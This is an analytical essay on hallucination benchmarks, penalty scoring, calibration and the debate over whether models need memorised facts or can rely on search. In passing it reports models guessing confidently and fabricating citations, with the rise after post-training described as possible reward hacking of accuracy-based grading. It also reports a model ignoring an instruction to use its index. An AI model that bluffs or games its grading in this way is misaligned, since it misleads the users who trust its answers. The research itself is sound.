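A fixed penalty can rank a model that declines every question above models that answer, because declining everything gives a net score of zero. When AA-Omniscience launched, a score of zero would have placed fourth out of 36 models. On SimpleQA, it would have placed first, because the calculated net scores of all eight models in the original paper were negative, the best being −5.4 for o1-preview.

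A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of 0%. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists accuracy and the hallucination rate as separate components of the company's Intelligence Index, so this model would get full marks for its hallucination rate and zero for accuracy.

Ranking a silent model fourth is defensible only for the questions in the test. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, a tool that is wrong more often than right is worse than no tool. But testers chose these questions partly because models got them wrong. On everyday questions, most of the 36 models would probably give far more right answers than wrong ones, and a silent model would come last.

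Jackson and colleagues acknowledge the problem but say it is rare in practice. The most cautious model at launch still attempted 42% of the questions, and the next most cautious attempted 65%. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later version could halve the penalty for wrong answers. A model that answered everything and got half right would then score 25 instead of 0, while a model that declined everything would still score 0.

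Halving the penalty would also have changed the order of the models that did answer. Claude 4.5 Haiku had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26% at launch, so about 22% of its replies were wrong. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%, so about 49% were wrong. With the full penalty, Haiku scores higher, at about −6 compared with −10 for GPT-5, but with half the penalty GPT-5 scores about 14 and Haiku about 5.

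Artificial Analysis kept the full penalty in version 1.1. The problem is less pressing now that the best models score around 50, since a model that declined every question would score far below them.

### The version 1.1 leaderboard

Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on its leaderboard for version 1.1, with a net score of 54. Claude Opus 5.5 followed with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, and Carbon was next with 11%. Google and Anthropic both released newer models in November 2026.

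These figures are enough to work out how often the models were wrong. Subtracting Fable 5.1's net score from its accuracy shows that it answered about 22% of the questions wrong. It abstained or gave partly correct answers on the remaining 10%. Carbon's right answers minus its wrong answers equal 54% of the questions, and its wrong answers equal 11% of the questions it did not get right. Solving these two equations gives about 59% right, 5% wrong, and 37% declined or partly correct (the total exceeds 100% because of rounding).

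For every 100 questions, Fable 5.1 gives about nine more right answers than Carbon and about 17 more wrong ones. Excluding partly correct answers, about 24% of Fable 5.1's answers are wrong, compared with about 7% of Carbon's.

A press report, Voss (2026), *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, gives a different figure for Carbon, 4.2%, and describes it as the lowest rate among models that got at least 45% of the questions right. Artificial Analysis' own page gives 11% and is the better source. The press report may have confused Carbon with Argon, whose rate of 4% is the lowest on the page. Argon is also a more cautious model. Its net score is no higher than Fable 5.1's 46 and it makes very few errors, so it can't have answered more than about 49% of the questions correctly.

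The model with the highest accuracy has often not had the highest net score. At launch, Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, but Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score, and Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Anthropic's lead to a low hallucination rate. In Artificial Analysis's spring 2026 results, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, at 57%, but its net score was only 20, which implies that about 37% of its replies were wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest net score, at 33. By September, Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy and GPT-6 Astra the highest net score, although the gap between them was only one point.

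### How the penalty changes the order

The table shows how Fable 5.1 and Carbon would score with other penalties. All figures except Fable 5.1's accuracy and the two net scores are calculated from rounded numbers.

| Cost of a wrong answer | Confidence needed to answer | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (accuracy) | None | 68 | 59 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 57 | 56 |
| 1 (net score) | 50% | 46 | 54 |
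| 9 | 90% | About −130 | About 18 |

Fable 5.1 clearly beats Carbon if errors carry no penalty, but clearly loses to it if each error cancels out a right answer. With the penalty that Jackson and colleagues suggested, half a point per error, the two models are too close to separate. This score is the average of a model's accuracy and its net score, so readers can calculate it from the leaderboard.

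With a penalty of 9, Carbon still scores above zero, because about 93% of its attempted answers are right. No model did so in 2024, but Carbon's result comes from a different test and a prompt that encourages abstention.

The table assumes that the models would give the same answers whatever the penalty, which is unfair to Fable 5.1 in the bottom row. If the prompt had said that an error would lose nine points, the model might have declined to answer many of the questions it got wrong. How much its score would improve depends on how well it can tell its correct answers from its wrong ones, and a single run with one prompt can't show that.

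Jackson and colleagues say that their net score matches a model's usefulness in expectation, which is true for people to whom a wrong answer does about as much harm as a right one does good. But the harm varies a great deal. Someone who uses a model to find out where to start looking, and checks everything anyway, may lose only a minute to a wrong answer, so Fable 5.1 could well be the better choice for them. If a right answer saves five minutes of searching and a wrong one takes an hour to correct, k is 12, and a model should be more than 92% sure before it answers. In that case, Carbon is much safer than Fable 5.1.

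Artificial Analysis publishes both accuracy and the hallucination rate, so readers can choose their own penalty, k, for wrong answers. The share of all questions a model answered wrongly is its hallucination rate times the share it did not get right. The score is its accuracy minus k times the share answered wrongly.

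## The arguments over whether a model that can search needs memorised facts

All the scores so far come from tests in which the model can't look anything up. In practical use it often can, so a gap in its memory need not lead to a wrong answer or a refusal. If search works well enough, it may hardly matter how many facts the model has memorised.

Artificial Analysis and Karpathy take opposite sides on this question, but they are partly talking about different times. Jackson and colleagues at Artificial Analysis argue that stored knowledge will remain a key part of usefulness until smaller models know enough, and use tools well enough, to handle real-world tasks. That is compatible with Karpathy's description of a small model that he thinks people could have in 20 years. They disagree more sharply about whether more knowledge is good for a model. Jackson and colleagues say that knowledge of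 a field will always benefit a model working in it, whereas Karpathy thinks that memorised knowledge is probably holding models back.

### Knowing what to search for

One argument for memorised knowledge is that it can help a model search for the right thing. When Jackson and colleagues launched AA-Omniscience, they gave the example of a user who asks about MCP in a context where it clearly means Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to tools and data. A model that has never learned the term might search for "Multi Client Persistence" instead.

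Their paper illustrates the same problem with a chat in which models with little stored knowledge serve the user worse than models with a lot. With MCP, the user might type the acronym without explaining it, and the model would invent an expansion and search for that. The search engine would return pages about databases or nothing relevant, and the model would write a fluent answer about the wrong subject, even though the search tool had worked properly. A model that had memorised the term would search for "Model Context Protocol" and probably find the official documentation at once.

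One reply is that the model could have learned the meaning with one extra search, for "MCP" as the user typed it plus a few words from the conversation. But this works only if the model treats the acronym as unfamiliar, and the model in the example filled in a meaning without checking.

The argument is stronger when the question contains no unfamiliar word to look up. Suppose someone asks a model to draft a letter claiming compensation for an accident that happened years ago. The law may set a deadline for such claims. A model that has learned that such deadlines exist can look up the right one, but a model that hasn't may never search for it. It could still find the deadline by searching for general advice on compensation letters, but only if the first few pages mention it.

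Karpathy accepts part of this argument. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he said that a model that looked everything up couldn't think in its head, and that it would need a basic curriculum of knowledge without the esoteric parts.

That concession covers the vocabulary and main ideas of a field, which are most of what a model needs to write good queries. AA-Omniscience tests more obscure facts. A model doesn't need to know which Arkansas county a farm was in to write a good query about the court case. The query argument therefore supports using AA-Omniscience scores only if models that know more of these obscure facts also understand the basics better, which is plausible but needs separate evidence.

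### Looking up every claim

A long answer may contain dozens of facts, and few people want to wait while a model looks up each one. If each search takes five seconds, checking 100 claims in a briefing one after another would take more than eight minutes. Jackson and colleagues argue that a model with more stored knowledge can save its tools, which take time and resources, for when it needs them.

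In practice it could go much faster, because one good document may support twenty claims and a system can run several searches at once. Errors from memory also add up in long answers. If a model has a 99% chance of getting each of the 100 claims right, and its errors are independent, the briefing has a 37% chance of being free of errors. At 99.9% per claim, the chance is 90%. Anyone who needs an error-free briefing will want the model to look things up even if its recall is excellent.

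The blogger Sean Goedecke, in *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?*, argues conversely that memorised facts make a model more expensive to run. When someone asks which email in their inbox is most important, he writes, a large model runs its calculations through weights that store the plot of the anime series *Neon Genesis Evangelion* and the order of the kings of England. If an email does concern one of those subjects, a short summary from a search would be enough. He estimates the saving at multiple orders of magnitude.

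This is a fair description of a model that uses all its weights for every token (a word or piece of a word), but many current models divide most of their weights into groups called experts and use only a few groups for each token. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese lab DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights but uses 49 billion of them, about 3%, for each token. Facts stored in the idle weights take up memory but add little calculation. Removing them would help a great deal on a phone, but less in a data centre where thousands of users share the same copy.

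Whether a small model is cheaper also depends on the task. Suppose the large model costs D more to run on a task than the small one, and the small model needs n extra lookups that cost s each. The small model is cheaper overall if

n × s < D.

The value of n is close to zero for sorting email, but it may be in the dozens for a briefing on an unfamiliar industry. Goedecke could therefore be right about sorting email, and Jackson and colleagues could be right about the briefing.

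### Failing to notice ignorance

A search tool helps only when the model uses it. Jackson and colleagues point out that poorly calibrated models call tools unnecessarily and fail to call them when needed. A model that is confident a drug's maximum dose is 40 milligrams, when the true figure is 20, is unlikely to look it up. More stored knowledge would make such mistakes rarer.

Better calibration would also make them rarer, without adding any facts. Karpathy imagines a small model that can detect when it lacks a fact and looks it up. Jackson and colleagues come close to agreeing, suggesting that models with little knowledge but low hallucination rates, such as Claude 4.5 Haiku, may be particularly suitable for work with tools because they can detect which questions need one.

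In the launch results, Haiku declined or partly answered about 62% of the questions, and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, about 12%. If each model had searched in all those cases and always found the answer, Haiku would have gone from 16% correct to 78%, and GPT-5 from 39% to 51%. The same calculation for version 1.1 puts Gemini 4 Carbon at about 95% and Claude Fable 5.1 at 78%, although Claude Fable 5.1 had the higher measured accuracy.

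These are upper limits, because real searches sometimes fail and a partly correct answer wouldn't normally prompt a search. A model may also behave differently when it has a search tool. But the results show that memorising more facts doesn't protect a model that guesses whenever it lacks the answer.

Developers could tell a model always to search, rather than rely on its judgment, but models don't reliably follow that instruction. *The Library Theorem* (2026) describes a model that had a sound index to encyclopedia entries. The model recognised the subject, skipped the index and generated answers from memory, using an enormous number of tokens in the process.

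This result complicates the arguments on both sides. It supports the worry that models skip searches they should make, but the cause in this case was familiarity with the material, which comes from memorisation. A model that had never been trained on an encyclopedia would have had less memorised material to use in place of a search. The risk may be greatest on subjects a model has partly memorised, where it has seen enough to answer without searching but not enough to answer correctly. Extra training data would move some subjects out of that range and others into it.

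### Judging what the search returns

Search results can be wrong, and a model needs some background knowledge to notice. For example, a reference answer in SimpleQA Verified gives Lilongwe's longitude, 33.77 degrees, as its latitude. A model could reject that number if it knew that Malawi is in the tropics. Otherwise, it would have to copy the number or look for a second source.

A model should usually look for a second source anyway, and doing so requires no knowledge of geography. This check fails when the sources have copied each other, as pages about obscure subjects often do. Even then, a model that knows roughly where a place is can catch a large error. Knowing the latitude to four decimal places would let it catch small errors too, but then it wouldn't have needed to search.

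Some evidence suggests that small models are bad at this stage. *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that they get stuck for lack of knowledge more often than large models do, and that they also make worse use of relevant information they are given. If the finding holds generally, a very small model with a search engine would be weaker than Karpathy hopes. But it doesn't show that missing facts are why small models use information poorly. They may also reason less well, and using a source takes reasoning.

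### Working without a network

Some people have to work offline, for example at sea or in an organisation that keeps its computers off the internet. A model there has only its weights and the files on the machine. Those files can include a large document store for the model to search, but someone has to choose the documents in advance.

The models that have memorised the most facts are the hardest to run offline. Goedecke estimates that a phone running a model the size of Claude Sonnet 4 would need around 30 seconds for each token, because the weights don't fit in its memory and it would have to keep moving them in and out. Someone on a plane can therefore realistically use only a small model, with or without a document store. The argument for memorised knowledge is stronger for a company or government department that runs a large open model on its own servers.

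### Karpathy's cognitive core

The opposing argument is that developers should deliberately give up stored facts. Karpathy introduced the idea before his interview with Patel, in a post that Blockchain.News' *The Race for LLM Cognitive Core* dates to June 27, 2025. The LessWrong post *andrej karpathy on llm cognitive deficits* quotes Karpathy's opening line, which describes a model of a few billion parameters that "maximally sacrifices encyclopedic knowledge for capability". In the interview, he guessed that even one billion parameters might be enough.

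Karpathy's first premise is that training on internet text does two unrelated things to a model. It gives the model knowledge, and it builds the general mechanisms for solving problems and learning from the prompt. He wants to keep the mechanisms and remove most of the knowledge.

Karpathy had described the difficulty of separating reasoning from knowledge a year earlier, in a July 2024 post that appears on Simon Willison's blog. He wrote that demonstrations of thinking are "entangled" with knowledge in the training data. His solution was for models to get larger before they get smaller, because large models can help rewrite the data into a cleaner form for a smaller model to learn from. Goedecke doubts that this will fully separate the two. People learn reasoning techniques from concrete examples, and he suspects that removing a model's knowledge of the examples might also remove its ability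 to use the techniques. He also cites research by Anthropic in which large models had internal patterns for broad ideas such as "animal" or "pet", while a small model asked about dogs had only a pattern for "dog". If good reasoning depends on broad concepts, and those concepts take many parameters, a tiny core may be impossible whatever its training data.

Karpathy's next premise is that memory hinders models. He had recently written nanochat, a small program for training chatbots, and found that coding models kept misreading it. When several graphics chips train a model together, they have to share their results, and most programmers use a standard component for this. Karpathy had written his own version, which the coding models repeatedly tried to replace with the standard one because they remembered so much code that used it. He thinks models with less memory might be better at work that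 differs from what is on the internet.

The example is good, but it involves a habit more than a fact. Deleting the founding dates of Colombian municipalities from a model's weights would not stop it from preferring standard components. Deleting its knowledge of those components would make it less helpful to the many programmers who use them. Coding models have also improved a lot since October 2025 without anyone removing their knowledge.

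Karpathy considers people's poor memory an advantage because it forces them to look for general patterns. A model can memorise a random string after seeing it once or twice. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, replied to a related point in the interview by arguing that evolution gives people a lot of knowledge, or at least the seeds of it. If so, a forgetful child is a poor model for the cognitive core, because the child starts with inherited knowledge that a language model would have to get from its training data.

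Karpathy's remaining premise is that text in the prompt is more useful to a model than text it saw in training. He calls what a model remembers from training a "hazy recollection", like a book someone read a year ago, and compares the prompt to working memory. A model asked about a book will get things roughly right, but its answers will be much better if the relevant chapter is in the prompt. This is his most convincing premise, and Jackson and colleagues don't need to deny it, because their argument is about finding the right chapter.

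Karpathy says that a random document from a training set is usually garbage, and that models have to be very large because most of their parameters go to compressing such documents. If he is right, most of the capacity of today's largest models is wasted.

### Facts that change and facts that people can check

Search also makes facts easier to update and check, as the original paper on retrieval-augmented generation argued. A model's weights stay fixed after training, so a model working from memory will eventually name a former champion or quote last year's tax threshold. Closed-book tests can't reveal much of this problem, because few of their questions depend on new or changing facts. But many of the facts that professionals need are stable, such as what a 1963 court case was about.

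A looked-up fact also comes with a source. If a model takes the heat content of coke from a government table, the user can open the table and check the figure. If the model recalls the figure from memory, the user has to trust it or search for it themselves. This matters most in fields such as law, where the user may have to cite the source. But a link helps only if the page supports the claim and somebody reads it. A misread number with a link to a reputable source could do more harm than the same number offered as a guess.

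### Are the questions trivia?

People who favour search also object to the benchmark questions. In his 2024 post, Karpathy complained that models could recite the hashes of common numbers (strings of characters computed from them) and recall "really esoteric facts". If a test consists of such facts, a developer who works to raise the score is training the model to memorise things that few people will need.

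AA-Omniscience's choice of economically important fields is one answer to this. Another is that a test can be useful without resembling the questions people ask. A vocabulary test uses rare words because everyone knows the common ones, and someone who knows more rare words usually has a larger vocabulary overall. Similarly, a model that recalls more rare facts might know more overall.

An example shows the limits of this defence. Suppose Model A has learned every fact that appears at least 100 times in its training text, and Model B every fact that appears at least 1,000 times. On a test of facts that appear 300 times, A scores 100% and B scores 0%. On facts that appear 100,000 times, both score 100%. The hard test ranks the models correctly, but someone who asks only about common facts would never notice the difference.

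Professionals may ask rarer questions than most people do, because they already know the common facts of their field. A tax lawyer, for example, doesn't ask a model what a deduction is. The lawyer would benefit from A's extra knowledge but would have good reason not to rely on it, because even Fable 5.1 gets about a fifth of AA-Omniscience's questions wrong. The lawyer would want the model to look up any rare fact that matters.

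The matter depends on whether models that do better on these questions also do better on people's actual tasks. Neither the critics' argument that the questions are obscure nor Jackson and colleagues' argument that the fields are important can settle that.

### What developers of smaller models said in 2026

In *VibeThinker-3B*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) present a 3-billion-parameter model from the Chinese social media company Sina Weibo. They propose that reasoning with checkable results can fit into a small core because it consists of reusable procedures, such as trying out solutions and correcting errors. They think knowledge of the world needs many parameters because it has to cover so many separate facts and concepts.

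The table compares how four models from their report performed on a mathematics competition and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that require more knowledge.

| Model | Parameters | AIME 2026 (mathematics) | GPQA-Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VibeThinker-3B | 3 billion | 94.3 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 billion | 84.0 | 76.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 94.2 | 82.4 |
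| Gemini 3 Pro | Undisclosed | 91.7 | 91.9 |

In mathematics, VibeThinker-3B matches a model more than 200 times its size, but in science it scores 12 points lower. Xu and colleagues attribute this gap to a small model's limited room for knowledge. Size can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3.5-4B is only slightly larger than VibeThinker-3B and scores six points higher in science but ten points lower in mathematics. VibeThinker-3B was developed from a coding model, and most of its further training was in mathematics, programming and other reasoning, so it may have had less practice with scientific facts.

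The results support half of Karpathy's prediction. A very small model can reason extremely well about self-contained problems. The tests didn't give it a search tool, so they can't show whether it would find and use the facts it lacks.

*DeepSeek-V4* makes a similar comparison between two of DeepSeek's own models, V4-Flash and V4-Pro. It attributes Flash's lower knowledge scores to its smaller size (284 billion parameters). With more time to think, Flash did about as well as Pro on reasoning. As an agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks with tools, Flash matched Pro on several benchmarks but fell behind on the hardest ones.

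Missing knowledge could explain that last gap, but some of what had looked like a disadvantage of size came from training. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* reports that another round of fine-tuning in the summer of 2026 lifted Flash past Pro on independent tests, with no change to Flash's architecture. The result doesn't show how well Pro would have done with the same extra training.

DeepSeek's next model fits the case for knowledge better. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that the model performs as well as the leading closed models on standard agent benchmarks and can complete over 95% of real-world tasks. But it trails much larger models on scientific agent tasks that require expert-level knowledge. Jackson and colleagues would expect this pattern, in which tools and good reasoning are enough for most work but specialist fields also require knowledge. DeepSeek itself attributes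 the gap to knowledge, however, and the larger models may also reason better about science.

V4.1-Flash also makes it harder to distinguish remembering from looking up. Besides its 552 billion main parameters, it has 196 billion in Engram, a memory component from which it reads only a small part at a time. Anything in Engram would count as the model's own knowledge in a closed-book test, since Engram is part of the trained model. But the model retrieves it by a kind of lookup, without the delay of a web search.

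Before its final training, V4.1-Flash had about as much world knowledge as V4-Pro with a third of the parameters, or just under half if Engram is included. So better data or design can increase the amount of knowledge that fits in a model of a given size. If this continues, developers of small models may have to give up less knowledge than Karpathy assumes.

Both companies treat missing knowledge as a drawback of making a model small. Their results are some evidence that strong reasoning can fit into a small model, but they don't support Karpathy's bolder idea that a model would reason better if it had memorised less.

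### The cruxes

Both sides accept that a model needs some knowledge, but they disagree about how much is enough. Most of that disagreement rests on claims that experiments can test. The table lists the results each side should expect.

| Question | If memorised knowledge matters | If search and reasoning are enough |
|---|---|---|
| Can developers separate reasoning from facts? | Models that lose facts also reason worse | Small models with few facts reason as well as large ones |
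| Does knowledge improve searching? | With the same search tool, models with better recall find more answers | The gap nearly closes once weaker models can run a few more searches |
| Do models search when they need to? | Models keep skipping searches on subjects they wrongly think they know | Training in calibration fixes this without adding facts |
| Which approach costs less? | Extra lookups cancel out the savings from a small model | A small model is cheaper even with its lookups |
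| Do obscure facts predict useful work? | Among models that reason equally well, those with better recall do better work with tools | Recall adds nothing once reasoning is equal |

The answers could differ by field. Search may be enough for programming, where the documentation is online and the model can test its code by running it. It may not be enough in medicine, where a model has to recognise a rare disease before looking it up. The answers could also change over time, since search tools and calibration are improving and small models are coming to hold more knowledge.

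Some of the disagreement is about how much users should value speed or a source they can check. Experiments can measure how many seconds a search adds or how often a cited page supports a claim, but they can't settle that question. A lawyer who must cite a case anyway gains little from a model that has memorised it, but someone asking questions aloud while cooking may gain a lot from memorised facts.

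## The case that admitting ignorance matters most

A model that recalls few facts can still be useful if it declines the questions it would get wrong. Suppose Model A answers 100 questions and gets 60 right, but its replies don't show which 40 are wrong. Model B answers only 30, all correctly, and declines the other 70. Someone who needs every answer to be right has to check all 100 of A's answers but only has to look up the 70 that B declined, so B saves more work even though it gets half as many right. With a search tool, B could do those 70 lookups itself.

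Real models are rarely as reliable as B. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different wrong dates. They explain separately why models learn to produce such answers and why later training fails to stop them.

### Why training on true text produces falsehoods

The first explanation compares writing with a simpler task, judging whether a statement is valid. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones from the training text and half are random but plausible falsehoods. Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every piece of text. If the probability is above a cut-off (1 divided by the number of possible falsehoods), the statement counts as valid. Kalai and colleagues prove that

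falsehood rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

where V is the number of valid statements, E is the number of possible falsehoods, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the training text. Both corrections are usually small for facts like birthdays, since each person has one correct birthday and 364 wrong ones, and the first stage of training pushes δ down.

The factor of 2 comes from the design of the test. Suppose a fifth of the true text, weighted by how often it occurs, falls below the cut-off. True statements are half the test, so the model misclassifies at least 10% of the test. A model that imitates its training text will also produce low-probability statements about a fifth of the time. Nearly all of these will be false, because far more false statements than true ones fall below the cut-off. So a misclassification rate of 10% leads to a falsehood rate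 of about 20%.

The share of facts that appear only once in the training text indicates how large the problem is. If 20% of the birthday facts in the text appear exactly once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This follows from Alan Turing's estimate that when a fifth of the items in a sample have appeared only once, about a fifth of further items will be new. The model may have memorised some of the birthdays it saw once, but it has no way to work out those it never saw. It rarely makes mistakes about capital cities, which appear often in the text.

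Repetition isn't enough for models to recall every kind of fact reliably. Models often invent references to books and articles, even though real ones usually get many mentions. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that a neural network may be a worse way to store titles than a database.

The theorem covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate text. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never hallucinate if it answered only from a database of questions and answers or with a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else. It would also imitate human writing poorly, so its δ would be large. A developer can therefore remove these falsehoods, but only by moving the model away from pure imitation.

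### Why later training leaves the guessing in place

Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers try to do well on, because scoring by accuracy rewards guessing. They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for declining to answer. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, "I don't know" could score 3 or 4, while a fair answer with factual errors could score 5 or 6. They argue that the main benchmarks have to change because a few specialised hallucination tests can't outweigh them.

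On SimpleQA, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini got 16.0% of the questions right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. OpenAI's older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. A developer looking only at accuracy would pick o4-mini, though it made almost four times as many errors.

This shows that the tests reward guessing, but not that models guess because of the tests. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) compared open models before and after post-training, the later stages of training that turn a model that imitates text into an assistant. The rate of invented citations rose from 4.8% to 56.7%. That fits the theory, but assistants are also better at following instructions, including requests for sources they don't have. Naboulsi concludes that settling the cause would take an experiment that changes the reward during training.

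Search doesn't remove the incentive either. When a search fails to find the answer, a model under right-or-wrong grading still does better by guessing.

### Stating the threshold in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose putting the scoring rule in the prompt, so that a model is free to guess when errors carry no penalty and has a reason to hold back when the penalty is large. For example, the prompt might tell the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident, because a mistake loses three points, a correct answer earns one and "I don't know" earns zero. (The 2025 paper prints a penalty of two for this threshold, but its own formula gives three.) They would add such instructions to established tests, including the programming benchmark SWE-bench, which now grades an honest "I'm not sure this fix works" the same as a broken fix.

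Unlike the AA-Omniscience prompt, such an instruction gives the size of the penalty, so one model can be best at every threshold.

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tried this on SimpleQA with four leading models of the time. They also tested a simple way to reduce hallucinations, in which the model answers twice and declines if it judges that its answers disagree. The table shows the net scores, with one point deducted per error.

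| Model | No change | Rule stated | Two-answer check | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43 | 46 | 52 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 18 | 28 | 30 |
| Grok 4 | 2 | 22 | 21 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 14 | 14 | 17 |

Stating the rule helped every model, and for Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 it helped about as much as the check did. But without a stated rule, the check lowered all four models' accuracy, by 13 points for Grok 4, so a developer who cares about accuracy would have rejected the check.

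Kalai and colleagues also report that the check raises accuracy by one or two points when the prompt says that errors carry no penalty. But in that condition they changed the procedure so that the model picked the better of its two answers instead of declining, so the gain came from a second attempt and has nothing to do with admitting ignorance.

All four models declined to answer more often as the stated threshold rose, but not often enough. At thresholds of 75% and 90%, they all scored below zero without the check, so a model that declined every question would have scored higher.

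Changing the threshold in the prompt seems to have almost no effect on small models. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. With a 75% threshold in the prompt, they declined 20% of the questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", they declined 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have made them decline more often, but the rate fell by 0.8 percentage points.

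These models might have ignored the threshold because they couldn't estimate their own chances of being right, so Moon's prompt gave them a candidate answer, the probability that it was correct and the scoring rule. If the probability is 70%, a model should give the answer under a 50% threshold and withhold it under a 90% one. The models averaged 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule exactly.

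Moon's result suggests that some of the difference in small models' hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience may come from how strongly they react to the prompt's invitation to decline to answer, rather than how well they judge their own answers.

Another objection is commercial. Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*, by the academic Wei Xing, argues that the remedy would spoil the experience of using a chatbot. Xing writes that users want confident answers to everything, and that working out how certain an answer is takes extra computing power. The two-answer check needs three calls to the model instead of one, but a company could reserve it for questions where errors are serious and set a low threshold for casual chat. The objection is also weaker for a chatbot that can search, because the user gets a slightly slower answer instead of a refusal.

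### Can a model tell when it is likely to be wrong?

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the whole approach. They argue that language models only continue patterns in text and have no access to the world, so they can't detect that a fact is missing. In their view, better grading might teach a model to write "I don't know" more often, but this would be another pattern, unconnected to whether the answer was missing. They propose an outside program that checks each answer against a structured collection of facts and blocks any that fail. They report that it prevented every false answer in their tests.

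That shows that checking works where a reliable database covers the question. But a model can also decline selectively without an outside check. GPT-5-mini mostly declined the SimpleQA questions it would have got wrong. It was right on 43% of the questions it chose to answer. When Kalai and colleagues told it to guess if unsure, it answered almost everything. The share of questions it got right rose by 5.8 percentage points and the share it got wrong rose by 55.9 points, so only about 9% of the extra answers were right.

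Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, investigated how language models decide whether to abstain. They turned SimpleQA into a multiple-choice test and measured four models' confidence by the probability each gave to its chosen answer. Then they asked the same questions with an added option to abstain. Models tended to abstain where their confidence had been low, and confidence predicted abstention about ten times as strongly as alternatives such as question type. The researchers also directly changed the internal activity of one model, Google's Gemma 3 27B. It abstained less when they pushed its activity towards the pattern seen in high-confidence answers, and more when they pushed the other way.

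This is good evidence that refusals have some connection to what a model knows. The intervention is less conclusive than it looks, because Kumaran and colleagues defined high confidence partly by how little probability the model gave to abstaining. Some of the effect could therefore come from suppressing the abstain option.

### Measuring calibration

The usual way to measure calibration is to group a model's answers by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that are right. If a model is 80% confident in 50 answers and gets 30 of them right, the gap for that group is 20 points. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by group size.

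Wei and colleagues measured confidence on SimpleQA in two ways, and both have weaknesses. A stated percentage depends on how the model has learned to talk about certainty, while repeating the question takes more compute and fails when the model makes the same mistake every time. Testers with access to the model's output probabilities can use those instead. Kumaran and colleagues found that output probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than confidence expressed in words. Confidence in words still helped predict when a model would abstain, so the two measures probably capture somewhat different things.

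A low calibration error doesn't guarantee sensible refusals. A model that gets 40% of its answers right and reports 40% confidence in every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores can't help it decide which answers to withhold. Kalai and colleagues give a more extreme example, a model that hallucinates constantly but has zero calibration error because it answers every question wrongly and reports 0% confidence each time.

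Post-training may partly explain why models overstated their confidence on SimpleQA in 2024. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Moon saw a similar change in small open models, whose overconfidence on multiple-choice questions grew by about 9 points when developers trained them on preferences between answers.

The four models in the February 2026 experiment were still overconfident. A negative score with a 75% threshold means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model chose to give were right. The threshold is a stricter test than asking a model to state its confidence as a percentage, because it measures how the model acts on that confidence. Newer models may do much better. Gemini 4 Carbon was right on about 93% of the AA-Omniscience questions it attempted, though those were different questions with no stated threshold.

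### MiniCPM5-1B

MiniCPM5-1B, the model with the 1% hallucination rate, is a hard case for this view. The next lowest rate on Jackson and colleagues' leaderboard in September was 12%. The Chinese lab OpenBMB released the model in May 2026 with one billion parameters, about the size Karpathy suggested for a cognitive core. In its launch report, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave the model a net score of −1, against −70 to −89 for other models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, and praised its refusals as the more honest approach.

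The report doesn't give the model's accuracy, but the two scores limit it to about 1% at most, or 60 of the 6,000 questions. The hallucination rate rounds to 1%, so the model got at most about 1.5% of the questions wrong. Its net score rounds to −1, so its share of right answers was at least half a percentage point lower than its share of wrong ones.

The negative net score also means that MiniCPM5-1B was wrong more often than right when it did answer. A user who trusted it because of its 1% hallucination rate would have been misled by most of its answers. The model had learned to decline almost every question of this kind, which is different from recognizing which ones it could answer. It is safer than a model of the same size that invents thousands of answers, but a program that always printed "I don't know" would have scored slightly higher.

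Its successor, MiniCPM5-2B, is less extreme. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that it attempted 29% of the questions and answered 8% correctly, with a hallucination rate of 22% and a net score of −12. Its share of correct answers was at least seven percentage points higher than the smaller model's, but it did worse on hallucination rate and net score, which both penalise errors, because little more than a quarter of its attempts were correct.

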